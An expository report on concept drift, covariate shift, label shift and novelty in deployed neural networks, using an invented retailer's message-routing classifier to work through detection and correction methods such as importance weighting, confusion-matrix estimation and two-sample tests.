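# Concept drift, nonstationarity and novelty in deployed neural networks

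## What a trained network assumes about future data

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights, which a training procedure sets using past examples. Most organisations train a network once, on data from some past period, and then use it on new data with its weights fixed until someone updates it. Such a network is called a *deployed network*. Meanwhile, the source of its inputs keeps changing. For example, customers buy different things, a firm rewrites its rules, or a new product appears after training ends. Researchers usually call such changes concept drift, nonstationarity or novelty, but they disagree about which term applies to which change.

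Training a model only once is an old practice and still a common one. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (Webb, Hyde and colleagues, 2015) described most machine learning systems as working in batch mode, with a model that reflects the world as it was when the model was built. *Evolving Machine Learning in Non-Stationary Environments* (Cabrera Martin, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) gave much the same description. The alternative is online learning, in which a model keeps updating as new labelled examples arrive.

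The rest of this report uses one invented example. A retailer receives 10,000 support messages a week, and a network sorts them into three queues. Billing accounts for 50% of the messages (5,000), delivery for 30% (3,000) and returns for 20% (2,000). The network correctly sorts 95% of the messages that belong in each queue, so it makes 500 mistakes a week: 250 on billing messages, 150 on delivery and 100 on returns.

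### Training, testing and use

The network is trained by supervised learning, so each training example pairs an input x, here the text of a message, with a label y, the queue where a staff member decided it belonged. The theory treats each pair as a random draw from a joint distribution P(X,Y), which gives the probability of every possible combination of message and queue. Nobody can observe this distribution directly, and Read and Žliobaitė (2022) point out in *Learning from Data Streams* that recovering it would take infinitely many examples.

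For each message the network outputs three numbers between 0 and 1, one per queue, which sum to 1. A loss function turns this output and the correct label into a penalty. The usual choice for classification is cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the number that the network gave to the correct queue. An output of 0.9 for the correct queue costs about 0.11, and an output of 0.1 costs about 2.30. Training lowers the average loss over n examples,

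(1/n) Σ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ, w)),

where f(x, w) is the network's output for input x with weights w. The procedure works out how a small change to each weight would affect the average, moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats. When further steps bring no improvement, the engineers stop and fix the weights.

A low average on past examples is only a means to an end. What the retailer cares about is the probability of a mistake on a message that has not arrived yet. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, write this down with a simpler loss, 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. For messages, where a sum can replace their integral, the quantity is

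R(w) = Σ P(x,y) · L(y, f(x, w)),

taken over all possible messages and queues. Its name is the risk.

To estimate the risk, engineers hold back some labelled examples from training and count the network's mistakes on them. If the retailer holds back 10,000 messages and the network gets 95% of them right, the standard error of that figure is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 10,000), or about 0.2 percentage points. The network's true accuracy on messages from the same distribution as these 10,000 is therefore very likely within half a point of 95%.

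That last condition carries the whole inference. The classical theory, as Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023), in *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*, state it, assumes one and the same distribution at training, testing and application time. It also assumes that the examples are independent draws from it. Write P_train for the distribution behind the training and test sets and P_use for the one behind the messages that arrive later. The difference in risk is then

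R_use(w) − R_train(w) = Σ [P_use(x,y) − P_train(x,y)] · L(y, f(x, w)).

The test result carries over if the two distributions are identical, because every bracket is then zero, but if they differ, the test result alone guarantees nothing about the new risk. With the 0-or-1 loss, the gap can be as large as half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions, known as the total variation distance. At a distance of 0.10, accuracy could fall from 95% to 85%, stay the same or rise, depending on whether probability has moved towards or away from the messages that the network gets wrong.

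Testing on ten times as many messages from the same months would reduce the sampling error but not the gap between test and deployment performance. Holding out the most recent weeks instead of a random selection simulates deployment better, but it covers only changes that have already happened.

The independence assumption can fail separately. A fault in the payment system might fill one afternoon with hundreds of nearly identical messages, and 10,000 messages that include these would carry less information than 10,000 independent ones. Read and Žliobaitė distinguish this failure from drift, which violates the "identical" part of "independent and identically distributed", whereas successive data points can depend on each other even when the distribution never changes.

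### Two ways to take the distribution apart

A joint distribution can change in more than one way, and two factorisations help to describe how:

P(X,Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X) = P(Y) · P(X|Y).

P(X) is the distribution of inputs, or how often customers send each kind of text. P(Y|X) is the probability that a given text belongs in each queue. P(Y) is the share of messages that belongs in each queue, and P(X|Y) is how often each kind of text appears among messages in a given queue.

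Suppose the word "parcel" occurs in 2% of billing messages, 40% of delivery messages and 35% of returns messages. In a week of 10,000 messages, that makes 100, 1,200 and 700 messages with the word, or 2,000 altogether. Starting from the inputs, 20% of messages contain the word and 60% of those belong in delivery, so the share of all messages that do both is 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.12, or 1,200 messages. Starting from the queues, 30% of messages belong in delivery and 40% of those contain the word, which gives the same share, 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.12.

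Moreno-Torres and colleagues tie the choice of factorisation to cause and effect. In credit card fraud detection, they argue, the customer's behaviour determines the class, so P(X)P(Y|X) is the natural form; in medical diagnosis the disease produces the symptoms, so P(Y)P(X|Y) is. They therefore allow a shift in the inputs alone only in problems like fraud detection, and a shift in class frequencies alone only in problems like diagnosis. Webb and colleagues doubt that this restriction is useful, because in many real tasks some inputs cause the class, some are effects of it and others only share a cause with it, and many learning systems use only the correlation anyway. With support messages, for example, a late parcel causes a customer to write a certain text, but a rule applied to that text decides the queue, so both factorisations are useful for the same network.

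However, *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (Bayram, Ahmed and Kassler, 2022) uses Bayes' rule to show that a change in one of the four components brings a change in at least one other. For example, the class frequencies P(Y) result from applying P(Y|X) to all the inputs in P(X), so they cannot change unless P(Y|X) or P(X) does. An increase in returns messages will usually change P(Y|X) as well, because an ambiguous text mentioning a parcel becomes more likely to concern a return. P(Y|X) stays the same for a text that could belong to only one queue. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, notes that when the input determines the label, a change can count as both a shift in inputs and a shift in class frequencies. A useful definition therefore has to specify what stays fixed as well as what changes.

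### Three claims inside one assumption

Anyone who relies on last year's test result for next year's messages makes three assumptions, which people often treat as one and call "the stationarity assumption": that the joint distribution stays the same, that the label set (the fixed list of classes the network can output) is complete, and that the training period represents future periods.

Four changes will befall the retailer's network:

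- Customers send back more goods, so the share of returns messages rises, while a returns message reads just as it did before.
- The company changes its routing policy, and some messages that used to belong in one queue now belong in another.
- The mix of messages rises and falls in a yearly cycle.
- The company launches a subscription product, and customers write about it in messages that belong in none of the three queues.

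The extra returns and the new routing policy both contradict the claim that the joint distribution stays the same. The extra returns change P(Y) but leave P(X|Y) unchanged. The policy changes P(Y|X), because the same words from the same kind of customer now have a different correct answer. A change in P(X) alone would also contradict the claim, for instance if customers began to write shorter messages from their phones and the right queue for any given text stayed the same. *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013) draws similar distinctions using the example of a reader who wants relevant property news. A new editor may change the style of the articles, or a crisis may bring more articles about houses and fewer about holiday homes. If the reader buys a house and starts planning a holiday, relevant articles can become irrelevant without any change in the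 articles themselves.

Whether P(Y|X) has changed depends partly on what the engineers put into X. The text of a message does not state the routing policy. Bayram and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for influences that the available inputs do not record. Their example is a system that predicts the Earth's temperature from place, time and past readings alone, and makes errors because none of its inputs represents climate change. If the retailer's network received the policy's version number with each message, the new policy would be a new input value, and P(Y|X) could stay the same. The network would still need examples with the new value before it could use that information.

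The subscription product breaks the claim that the label set is complete. It also changes the joint distribution, since a class whose probability was zero now has a positive one, which is why Bayram and colleagues classify new classes as changes in P(Y). The network's three outputs, for billing, delivery and returns, sum to 1, so if it must choose a queue, it sends every subscription message to a wrong one, whatever its weights. After a rise in returns or a new policy, however, the same network could still give good answers with different weights.

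A yearly cycle can make the training period unrepresentative of later periods. If the training messages date from March to May, January's messages may look quite unlike them, even if every year exactly repeats the one before. A full year of training data would cover the cycle, though its average mix might match few individual weeks. Training data can also be unrepresentative when the world hasn't changed. Moreno-Torres and colleagues list biased sampling as a cause of mismatch, separate from a changing environment. For example, the people who collect the data may save money by sampling one class less often than it occurs.

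A single strange message does not contradict any of the three claims. Gama and colleagues treat a one-off deviation as an outlier, which requires no adaptation. Bayram and colleagues report a proposal to call a change drift only if the new distribution persists for at least two points in time.

### Conflicting names

The literature has no settled vocabulary for these changes. Moreno-Torres and colleagues called the inconsistency "a disservice to the field" and collected contradictory definitions of covariate shift. Some require P(Y|X) to stay fixed, one requires it to change, and others do not mention it. The review proposed a standard, but it did not prevail. *Learning under Concept Drift* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) acknowledged that standard but kept "concept drift" for any change in P(X,Y), because a growing number of publications used the term that way. *Learner-based Concept Drift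 Detection* (2026) uses the same broad definition.

Writers also disagree about what "nonstationary" means. Sugiyama and Kawanabe (2012), in *Machine learning in non-stationary environments*, deal specifically with covariate shift, whereas *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses "nonstationarity" as the general term for shifts in inputs, labels and concepts. Read and Žliobaitė treat nonstationarity and drift as the same thing, but Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023), in *A Remark on Concept Drift for Dependent Data*, reject this for data points that depend on one another. Bayram and colleagues name seasonality as a cause of concept drift, while Read and Žliobaitė consider a summer that is hot every year part of the concept, not drift.

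| Source | Any change in P(X,Y) | A change in P(Y\|X) | "Nonstationary" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moreno-Torres and colleagues | dataset shift | concept shift, if P(X) stays fixed | describes an environment that can cause a shift |
| Gama and colleagues | concept drift | real concept drift | describes the setting in which drift arises |
| Webb and colleagues | concept drift | class drift | another name for concept drift |
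| Read and Žliobaitė | concept drift, if unforeseeable | no separate name; "real drift" is a change in P(X\|Y) | equivalent to concept drift |
| *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* | nonstationarity | concept shift | the general term |
| Usage adopted here | distribution change | concept drift | describes a process whose joint probabilities depend on when one looks |

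An engineer who reads "drift detected" on a monitoring screen cannot tell whether the customers, the rules or the season changed. Here, *distribution change* means any difference between P(X,Y) in training and in use. *Covariate shift* is a change in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays the same, and *label shift* is a change in P(Y) while P(X|Y) stays the same. *Concept drift* is a change in P(Y|X), unless the change results only from new class frequencies with P(X|Y) fixed, in which case it is label shift. *Nonstationarity* is a property of a process over time, such as a trend or a seasonal cycle, and *novelty* is the arrival of a class missing from the label set.

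## Changes in the inputs or class frequencies

Covariate shift leaves P(Y|X) unchanged, and label shift leaves P(X|Y) unchanged. These fixed conditional distributions make it possible to correct for the shifts.

In *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) give the example of a pneumonia predictor that flags about 0.1% of patients for several months and then 5% in one week of January. During an epidemic, a cough becomes stronger evidence of pneumonia, so P(Y|X) changes, but P(X|Y) stays the same because the disease still causes the same symptoms. This is label shift. Under covariate shift, the mix of patients would change, but the same findings would imply the same chance of pneumonia as before. They note that labels from the old period alone are not enough to correct the predictor without an assumption such as label shift or covariate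 shift.

### Why new inputs cause errors

A network that had learned P(Y|X) correctly for every possible text would pick the most probable queue for each message, and no other rule could be more accurate. A change in P(X) alters only how often each text arrives, so the most probable queue for each text stays the same and retraining would gain nothing. Accuracy could still fall if customers sent more texts that are truly ambiguous, but no choice of weights would prevent that.

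Real networks fall short of this because training minimises the average loss over the training inputs. A kind of text that makes up 0.1% of the examples barely affects that average, and where there are no examples, the loss does not directly constrain the output. DataEval's *Distribution Shift*, a guide to a toolkit for testing datasets, gives the example of a vehicle detector trained mostly on clear daytime images and then used in heavy fog. Fog doesn't change which objects are vehicles, but the detector had few foggy images to learn from.

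Suppose that 400 of the retailer's 10,000 weekly messages are very short ones from phones, and that the network missorts 100 of them. Its other 400 weekly mistakes fall on the remaining 9,600 messages. Short messages then rise to 4,000 of the 10,000, while the mix of texts within each kind stays the same. The network now makes 1,000 mistakes on the short messages and 250 on the other 6,000, so accuracy drops from 95% to 87.5%, although the right queue for any given text is the same as before. If the extra messages had been of a kind that the network sorts correctly 95% of the time, the inputs could have changed just as much without reducing accuracy.

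### Importance weighting

Since P(Y|X) has not changed, old labelled examples are still correct and merely occur in the wrong proportions. Importance weighting multiplies the loss on each one by the ratio r(x) = P_use(x) / P_train(x). The training distribution then cancels:

Σ P_train(x) · P(y|x) · r(x) · L(y, f(x, w)) = Σ P_use(x) · P(y|x) · L(y, f(x, w)).

The right-hand side is the risk on the new inputs. Engineers can estimate that risk by computing the left-hand side from old labels, or train a network for the new inputs by minimising the left-hand side. Short messages have gone from 4% to 40% of the total, so each gets a weight of 10, and the others each get 0.60 / 0.96 = 0.625. The held-out set has 500 known mistakes, 100 on short messages and 400 on the others, so the weighted total is 100 × 10 + 400 × 0.625 = 1,250. This is the right answer, and calculating it requires no new labels.

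The method fails where P_train(x) is zero, because there are no old examples to reweight, and it becomes unreliable well before P_train(x) reaches zero. If the held-out set had contained four short messages instead of 400, each would have a weight of 1,000, and four labels would determine the estimate for 40% of the new messages. Even with weights of 10 and 0.625, the 10,000 labelled messages are equivalent to only about 2,300 equally weighted ones, by the usual formula (Σr)² / Σr². *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, a 2026 paper on this difficulty, points out that much of the existing theory assumes that the ratio either has an upper limit or is known exactly.

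In practice, engineers have to estimate the ratio from samples. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) reports that these estimates get much worse when the two distributions are far apart, and describes two ways to steady the weights. One raises the ratio to a power λ between 0 and 1, and the other replaces its denominator with the mixture (1 − λ)P_train(x) + λP_use(x). With λ = 0.5, the first shrinks the weight of 10 to about 3.2, and the second shrinks it to about 1.8. Both make the estimate steadier but introduce a systematic error.

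Weighting the training examples can also have little lasting effect in large networks. A small model that cannot fit all its training data must make some mistakes, and the weights influence which ones. A large network can often fit every training example, so there may be no mistakes to trade off. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks to tell cats from dogs with class weights as uneven as 256 to 1. The weights mattered early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the data most of them had no visible effect. Penalizing large network parameters restored part of the effect, but how much depended on the strength of the penalty, and there is no obvious way to choose that strength.

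There is also a theoretical case for leaving the weights out. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, considered model families that contain the true P(Y|X). They proved that ordinary unweighted training is then optimal up to a constant factor, with an excess loss on the new inputs of order

Tr(I_T · I_S⁻¹) / n.

Here n is the number of training examples, and I_S and I_T are the Fisher information matrices, which measure how much information the training inputs and the new inputs give about the model's parameters. The expression is large when the new inputs depend on parameters that the training inputs hardly constrain, so sparse training data still hurt accuracy even here. If the family does not contain the truth, weighting can work better, provided the ratio is bounded. Ge and colleagues argue that large modern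 models come close to containing the truth, but their main theorem assumes a training loss with a single minimum, and deep networks generally have many. For the retailer, a few hundred newly labelled short messages would probably help more than any reweighting of the old ones.

### Correcting for new class frequencies

The rise in returns is a label shift. Say that billing falls from 50% to 30% of messages, returns rise from 20% to 40%, and delivery stays at 30%. By Bayes' rule, P(y|x) is proportional to P(x|y) · P(y). Only the second factor has changed, so multiplying each output by the new class frequency over the old one, and then rescaling so that the results sum to 1, gives the new probabilities:

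P_use(y|x) = [P_use(y) / P_train(y)] · P_train(y|x) / Σ_k [P_use(k) / P_train(k)] · P_train(k|x).

The sum runs over all classes k. Take a message for which the network's outputs are 0.5 for billing, 0.4 for returns and 0.1 for delivery:

| Queue | Old output | New / old frequency | Product | Corrected output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | 0.5 | 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Returns | 0.4 | 0.40 / 0.20 = 2 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
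| Delivery | 0.1 | 0.30 / 0.30 = 1 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

The best answer changes from billing to returns without retraining, but the calculation requires calibrated outputs, which means that under the old frequencies, 40% of messages with an output of 0.4 for returns were returns messages.

An accuracy chart would not have shown that this correction was needed, because the network still sorts 95% of each queue's messages correctly. It makes 150 mistakes on billing, 150 on delivery and 200 on returns, for a total of 500, the same as before. But the uncorrected network sends every message with the outputs in the table to billing, and two thirds of those messages now belong in returns.

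### Estimating the new frequencies without labels

The retailer may not know that returns now make up 40% of messages. Counting the network's own decisions gives a slightly wrong answer because some of the decisions are mistakes. If the mistakes divide evenly between the two wrong queues, the network sends 95% of returns messages and 2.5% of all other messages to returns. When the true share of returns is q, the share it sends there is

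0.95q + 0.025(1 − q) = 0.025 + 0.925q.

This week it sent 3,950 of 10,000 messages to returns, so q = (0.395 − 0.025) / 0.925 = 0.40.

When the network makes some mistakes more often than others, the same reasoning gives a set of linear equations. Their coefficients form the confusion matrix, which records how often the network assigns messages of each class to each queue. Engineers estimate this matrix from held-out data and apply its inverse to the observed shares to estimate the true ones. Lipton and colleagues call the method Black Box Shift Estimation and show that it works even if the network's outputs are uncalibrated. It requires that P(X|Y) has not changed, that the training data include every class that now occurs, and that the matrix is invertible.

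A weak classifier can satisfy the last condition and still give useless estimates. *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (2022) warns that inverting the matrix can magnify small errors in it. In the retailer's case, an error of one percentage point in the observed share becomes an error of 1.1 points in q. If the network sorted only 40% of each queue correctly and sent 30% to each wrong queue, the observed share would be 0.3 + 0.1q, and the same error would become ten points. If the network could not tell two classes apart at all, the matrix would have no inverse.

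The alternative is expectation maximisation, which uses the full outputs. It starts from the old frequencies, corrects every message's outputs with the current frequencies, as in the table above, and averages the corrected outputs to get new frequencies. It then repeats the last two steps. If the retailer's outputs carried no more information than the choice of queue, the estimate for returns would go from 20% to 36.5% after one round and 39.5% after two, and would converge to 40%.

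Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, proved that the likelihood has no false peaks where expectation maximisation could get stuck. They found that the method depends heavily on calibration. Dividing the raw scores by one constant, the popular fix for overconfident networks, left the average outputs biased towards some classes. Adding an adjustable offset for each class removed much of the bias, and expectation maximisation then beat the confusion-matrix methods on digits, small photographs and retinal scans. Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation*, attribute the weakness of the matrix method to lost information, because it treats an output of 0.51 for a class much like one of 0.99. Zhang (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*,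 updates the estimated class frequencies after each example and reports better estimates than expectation maximisation on two standard image datasets.

Neither approach can detect that its main assumption is false. Suppose returns still make up 20% of messages, but billing customers have started to write "money back", a phrase the network associates with returns. If the network again sends 3,950 messages to returns, the matrix calculation again gives 40%, and the correction moves even more billing messages into the wrong queue. Messages from a class missing from training also distort the estimate. *Robust Label Shift Quantification* (2025) develops estimators that tolerate some outliers and contaminated data, but they cannot correct the estimate when the wording of a whole class has changed.

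### Testing whether the inputs have changed

Monitoring systems often use two-sample tests, which need no labels and measure how surprising the difference between two samples would be if both came from the same distribution. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test applies to one numeric feature at a time, such as message length. For each length z, it compares the share of old messages with length at most z to the share of new messages with length at most z. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two shares.

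Maximum mean discrepancy compares whole lists of numbers. It relies on a similarity function, usually k(a,b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / σ), which is 1 for identical points and close to 0 for distant ones. The statistic is

average k(old, old) + average k(new, new) − 2 × average k(old, new),

which is near zero when old and new points resemble each other as much as they resemble their own kind. To judge its size, one shuffles the labels "old" and "new" many times and recomputes it. Unlike separate tests on each number, this can pick up a change in how the numbers vary together.

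Raw texts and images have too many dimensions for either test to work well, so engineers often apply the tests to a network's internal activations or outputs instead. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, simulated shifts in image data, such as by adding noise or removing part of one class, and compared several ways to compress the images before testing. Using the outputs of an already trained classifier worked best. When they tested K numbers separately, they used the Bonferroni correction, which lowers the p-value threshold to 0.05 / K to limit false alarms. For the retailer's three outputs, the threshold would be about 0.017.

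A significant result is evidence that P(X) has changed, but it does not measure the size of the change or show whether it involves inputs that the network gets wrong. With 10,000 messages in each sample, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov gap of about 0.019 is significant at the 5% level, so a rise from 40% to 42% in the share of messages under 100 characters is enough. With a million in each, a change of 0.2 percentage points is enough. DataEval limits the effective sample size to 75 in one of its tests because large batches would otherwise trigger alarms over trivial differences.

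Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, examined the IEEE-CIS fraud data while choosing datasets for a study of retraining policies. The data contain 590,000 transactions with 428 features, and 3.5% of the transactions are fraudulent. Dasari compared the earlier and later halves using Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests and found shifts in 190 features at p < 0.001, where chance alone would produce fewer than one. Yet task performance either did not fall or fell inconsistently across the time gaps Dasari tried. This was one dataset, screened for experiments with a linear classifier, so it cannot establish how often such shifts are harmless for neural networks.

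Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, trained a neural network on hospital records from before 2018 to predict death within 14 days, then tested it on records from successive six-month periods. The data shifted, but performance barely fell. When they instead trained on patients aged 18 to 52 and added other age groups to the test data, performance clearly dropped.

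### Telling harmful from harmless shifts

Some newer monitors check for disagreement between models. Different models that fit the training data tend to agree where those data were dense, but can differ where they were sparse. Detectron, described in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025), trains a second model to disagree with the deployed one on new unlabelled inputs. It raises an alarm if the second model disagrees much more often than it would on old inputs. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues avoid the extra training by sampling many alternative predictions from the network's last layer. Their monitor rarely raised an alarm on the later hospital data and detected the age shift. Its results were inconsistent on a small heart-disease dataset. With 50 unlabelled patients, it detected the harmful shift 69% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 33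 percentage points between runs.

The largest of these comparisons, *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), covers 14 datasets and two networks pretrained for tabular data. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues counted a shift as harmful if accuracy fell by more than 4.8 points, which made seven shifts harmful and seven benign. A test based on maximum mean discrepancy raised a false alarm every time on five of the seven benign shifts, including one in census income data where accuracy rose by 9.4 points. Their own disagreement method raised no alarm there, and it detected most of the harmful shifts. But it almost always raised a false alarm on bank-marketing and diabetes data, and they tuned its learning rate for each dataset using known shifted examples, which a real deployment would not have.

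They also give a mathematical reason to expect such false alarms. If P(Y|X) stays fixed, the change in accuracy depends only on how much probability moves into or out of the region where the model makes mistakes. In the retailer's case, that region's probability rose from 5% to 12.5%. A monitor that uses only inputs or activations also reacts to shifts outside that region, and without labels it can't reliably locate the mistakes.

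### Estimating accuracy without labels

An engineer might want an estimate of current accuracy instead of an alarm. A network's average confidence is an easy proxy, but it misses errors that the network makes with high confidence. Importance weighting works if the inputs have really undergone covariate shift, but a software fault can violate that condition. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a tree-based model that predicts which customers will leave a music streaming service. In one simulation, customers really became less active. In another, a failed database join recorded zero activity for a random half of them. Both changes lower recorded activity, but customers who wrongly appear inactive are no more likely to leave than before.

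They compared importance weighting with optimal transport. Optimal transport pairs each new record with an old labelled one and copies its label, assuming that only the recording has changed. The table gives the average error in the estimated F1 score, a measure of classification quality between 0 and 1.

| What changed | Assuming no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
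| Customers' behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| A failed join | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method did well only when its own assumption held. When both changes occurred together, assuming no change gave better results than either method. The remedies also differ, since new behaviour may require retraining and a failed join requires repairing the database.

Other estimators have similar limits. *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (2026) compares a label-free estimate of accuracy with the true accuracy of graph neural networks, which classify linked items, as a simulated shift grows. The estimate follows the decline in accuracy closely but not exactly, while the old validation figure stays the same.

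If the shift could be of any kind, a few new labels are more useful than a better estimator. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) makes this point for classifiers that output a set of possible classes. Old labels and unlabelled new inputs are not enough to determine how the scores for each class are now distributed, but a labelled sample of the new inputs is. Rabanser and colleagues suggest labelling the inputs that look most unlike the old data and checking the model on those. This can reveal a problem with few labels, but it overstates the error rate if the unusual inputs are also the hardest. A random sample avoids that bias, and it need not be large. If the retailer's staff labelled 400 random messages from the week when short ones surged, the measured accuracy would have a standard error of about 1.7 points, small enough to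 tell 87.5% from 95%.

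## Concept drift as a change in the correct answers

Unlike covariate shift and label shift, concept drift makes some of the old labels wrong.

Suppose the retailer moves responsibility for damaged parcels from the returns team to the delivery team. Messages about damaged parcels make up 8% of traffic, or 800 a week, and customers keep writing them as before. The network still sends 760 of them (95%) to returns, which is now the wrong queue. It sorts 8,740 of the other 9,200 correctly, so accuracy falls from 95% to about 87.4%. Some of the 40 damaged-parcel messages that it used to missort may have gone to delivery, which is now correct, but they would raise accuracy by at most 0.4 points.

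The policy also raises delivery's share of messages from 30% to 38% and lowers returns' share from 20% to 12%. But this is not label shift, because damaged parcels used to account for 40% of returns messages and now account for none. The label-shift correction would fail because the network makes the same decisions as before, so a calculation from its confusion matrix would still put returns at 20%.

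### Which changes count as drift

Surveys that define concept drift as any change in P(X,Y) still distinguish between kinds of change. Gama and colleagues argue that only changes that affect predictions require adaptation, and they deal mainly with changes in P(Y|X). Lu and colleagues distinguish drift in P(X) alone, in P(Y|X) alone and in both. Webb and colleagues call a change "pure" if it affects only P(X) or only P(Y|X). Under this broad definition, a drift alarm is a reason to investigate, but the right response could range from doing nothing to collecting new labels.

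*Time to Retrain?* (Pham, Premkumar and colleagues, 2024) defines concept drift much more narrowly, as a change in P(Y|X) while P(X) stays the same. After such a change, the old examples give outdated information about some inputs, and reweighting them by input frequency cannot fix that.

*Learning under Concept Drift: an Overview* (Žliobaitė, 2010) argues that the distinction between "real" drift (in P(Y|X)) and "virtual" drift (in P(X|Y)) is not essential in practice, because Bayes' rule makes one depend on the other. On this view, the pattern of change over time is what matters, because it determines which past examples to train on. This is reasonable in the setting Žliobaitė considers, where the correct label arrives after every prediction and the learner can keep checking which past data still help.

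The distinction matters more for a deployed network with few new labels. Suppose the engineers retrain on 10,000 old messages and 1,000 new ones. Among the damaged-parcel messages, 800 have the old label and 80 have the new one. A network that fitted this mixture well would give delivery a probability of about 9% and keep sending these messages to returns. Mixing old and new messages would have done no harm after the surge in short messages, because the old labels for short messages were still right. For the damaged-parcel messages, the engineers need to drop or relabel the 800 outdated examples. Since the new policy is a simple rule, staff could relabel them without waiting for new messages.

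The narrow definition is hard to apply when a kind of input never occurred in training, because there is no old P(Y|X) to compare with the new one. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the usual measure of concept shift is ill-defined when the old and new inputs do not fully overlap, and proposes a replacement that engineers can estimate from finite samples. The problem is common with text, because long messages rarely repeat word for word. In practice, engineers have to compare kinds of message, such as reports of a damaged parcel, and the result depends on how they group the messages.

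### Measuring the size of a drift

Webb and colleagues define several measures using a distance D(t,u) between the distributions at times t and u. They leave the choice of D open.

- *Magnitude* is D(t,u), the distance between the start and the end.
- *Duration* is u − t.
- *Path length* is the total distance travelled on the way. One divides the period into ever shorter steps and adds up the distances between successive points.
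- *Rate* is the speed of change at one moment. The average rate is path length divided by duration.
- *Scope* is the part of the input domain for which P(Y|X) changes.

The drift caused by the new routing policy has a magnitude of 0.08 under the total variation distance. Under the Hellinger distance, which uses the square roots of the probabilities, it is √0.08, or about 0.28, so a magnitude is hard to interpret without knowing which distance was used. If the retailer introduced the policy, withdrew it and introduced it again within four weeks, the total variation magnitude would still be 0.08, but the path length would be 0.24 and the average rate 0.06 a week. The drift's scope is limited to texts about damaged parcels, which are 8% of traffic.

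A large drift in P(Y|X) does not always cause a large loss of accuracy, and some drift improves accuracy. Webb and colleagues describe a factory that makes equal numbers of two products, a and b, each with a 10% chance of a defect. The factory then halves the defect rate of product a.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| P(defect \| a) | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| P(defect \| b) | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| P(a and defect) | 0.05 | 0.025 |
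| P(b and defect) | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| P(defect) | 0.10 | 0.075 |
| P(a \| defect) | 1/2 | 1/3 |

This is concept drift because P(Y|X) has changed for one of the two products while P(X) has stayed the same. A classifier that always predicts "no defect" is still the most accurate, and its error rate falls from 10% to 7.5%. But anyone who uses the defect probabilities, for example to decide which products to inspect, needs new ones. The label-shift correction would not give the right probabilities, because it would assign both products a defect rate of 7.5%, which is the average across the two but not the actual rate for either.

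Magnitude also affects how long learning systems take to recover, though larger drifts don't always take longer. Webb and colleagues generated 100 artificial data streams, changed P(Y|X) abruptly after 100,000 examples, and let 13 learning algorithms, none of them neural networks, continue to learn. Naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier, took longer to recover from larger drifts. Several kinds of decision tree took equally long at every magnitude. One algorithm with a built-in drift detector recovered much faster from a drift of magnitude 1.0 than from one of 0.5 or 0.75, perhaps because it detected the largest drift sooner. Webb and colleagues regard these results as preliminary.

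### Abrupt, gradual and recurring drift

An abrupt drift replaces one distribution with another almost at once. The routing policy is abrupt if it takes effect for everyone on a Monday morning. Writers use "gradual" for two different patterns, as Žliobaitė points out. In one, the old and new distributions are both active for a while and the new one becomes steadily more frequent. In the other, often called incremental drift, the distribution passes through many slightly different versions. Webb and colleagues write the first pattern as a mixture,

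P_t(X,Y) = (1 − f_t) · P_old(X,Y) + f_t · P_new(X,Y),

where f_t rises from 0 to 1.

If the retailer's staff adopted the policy one by one over eight weeks, f_t would be about 0.5 after four weeks. Half of the 800 damaged-parcel messages would belong in each queue, the network would get 380 of them right, and overall accuracy would be 91.2%. Retraining then would achieve little, because identical texts would have different correct answers depending on who handled them. No classifier that sees only the text would, on average, get more than half of these messages right.

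In recurring drift, an earlier distribution comes back. For example, the retailer might let the delivery team handle damaged parcels only when the returns team is overloaded. The engineers could then keep both sets of weights and switch between them, which would be quicker than relearning the policy after every change. Webb and colleagues also describe "blips", such as a one-day online sale, after which the old distribution returns. A system that adapts to a blip can lose accuracy if it doesn't restore the old model afterwards.

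The boundaries between these categories depend on thresholds that somebody has to choose, such as the longest transition that still counts as abrupt. The formal definitions also assume that drift happens between stable periods, but Webb and colleagues doubt that many data streams behave this way.

### Drift caused by an unrecorded variable

Hidden context can change P(Y|X) even when every rule stays the same. If U is the unrecorded variable, then

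P(y|x) = Σ_u P(y|x,u) · P(u|x),

where the sum runs over all values of U. If P(u|x) changes, P(y|x) usually changes as well, even if P(y|x,u) is constant.

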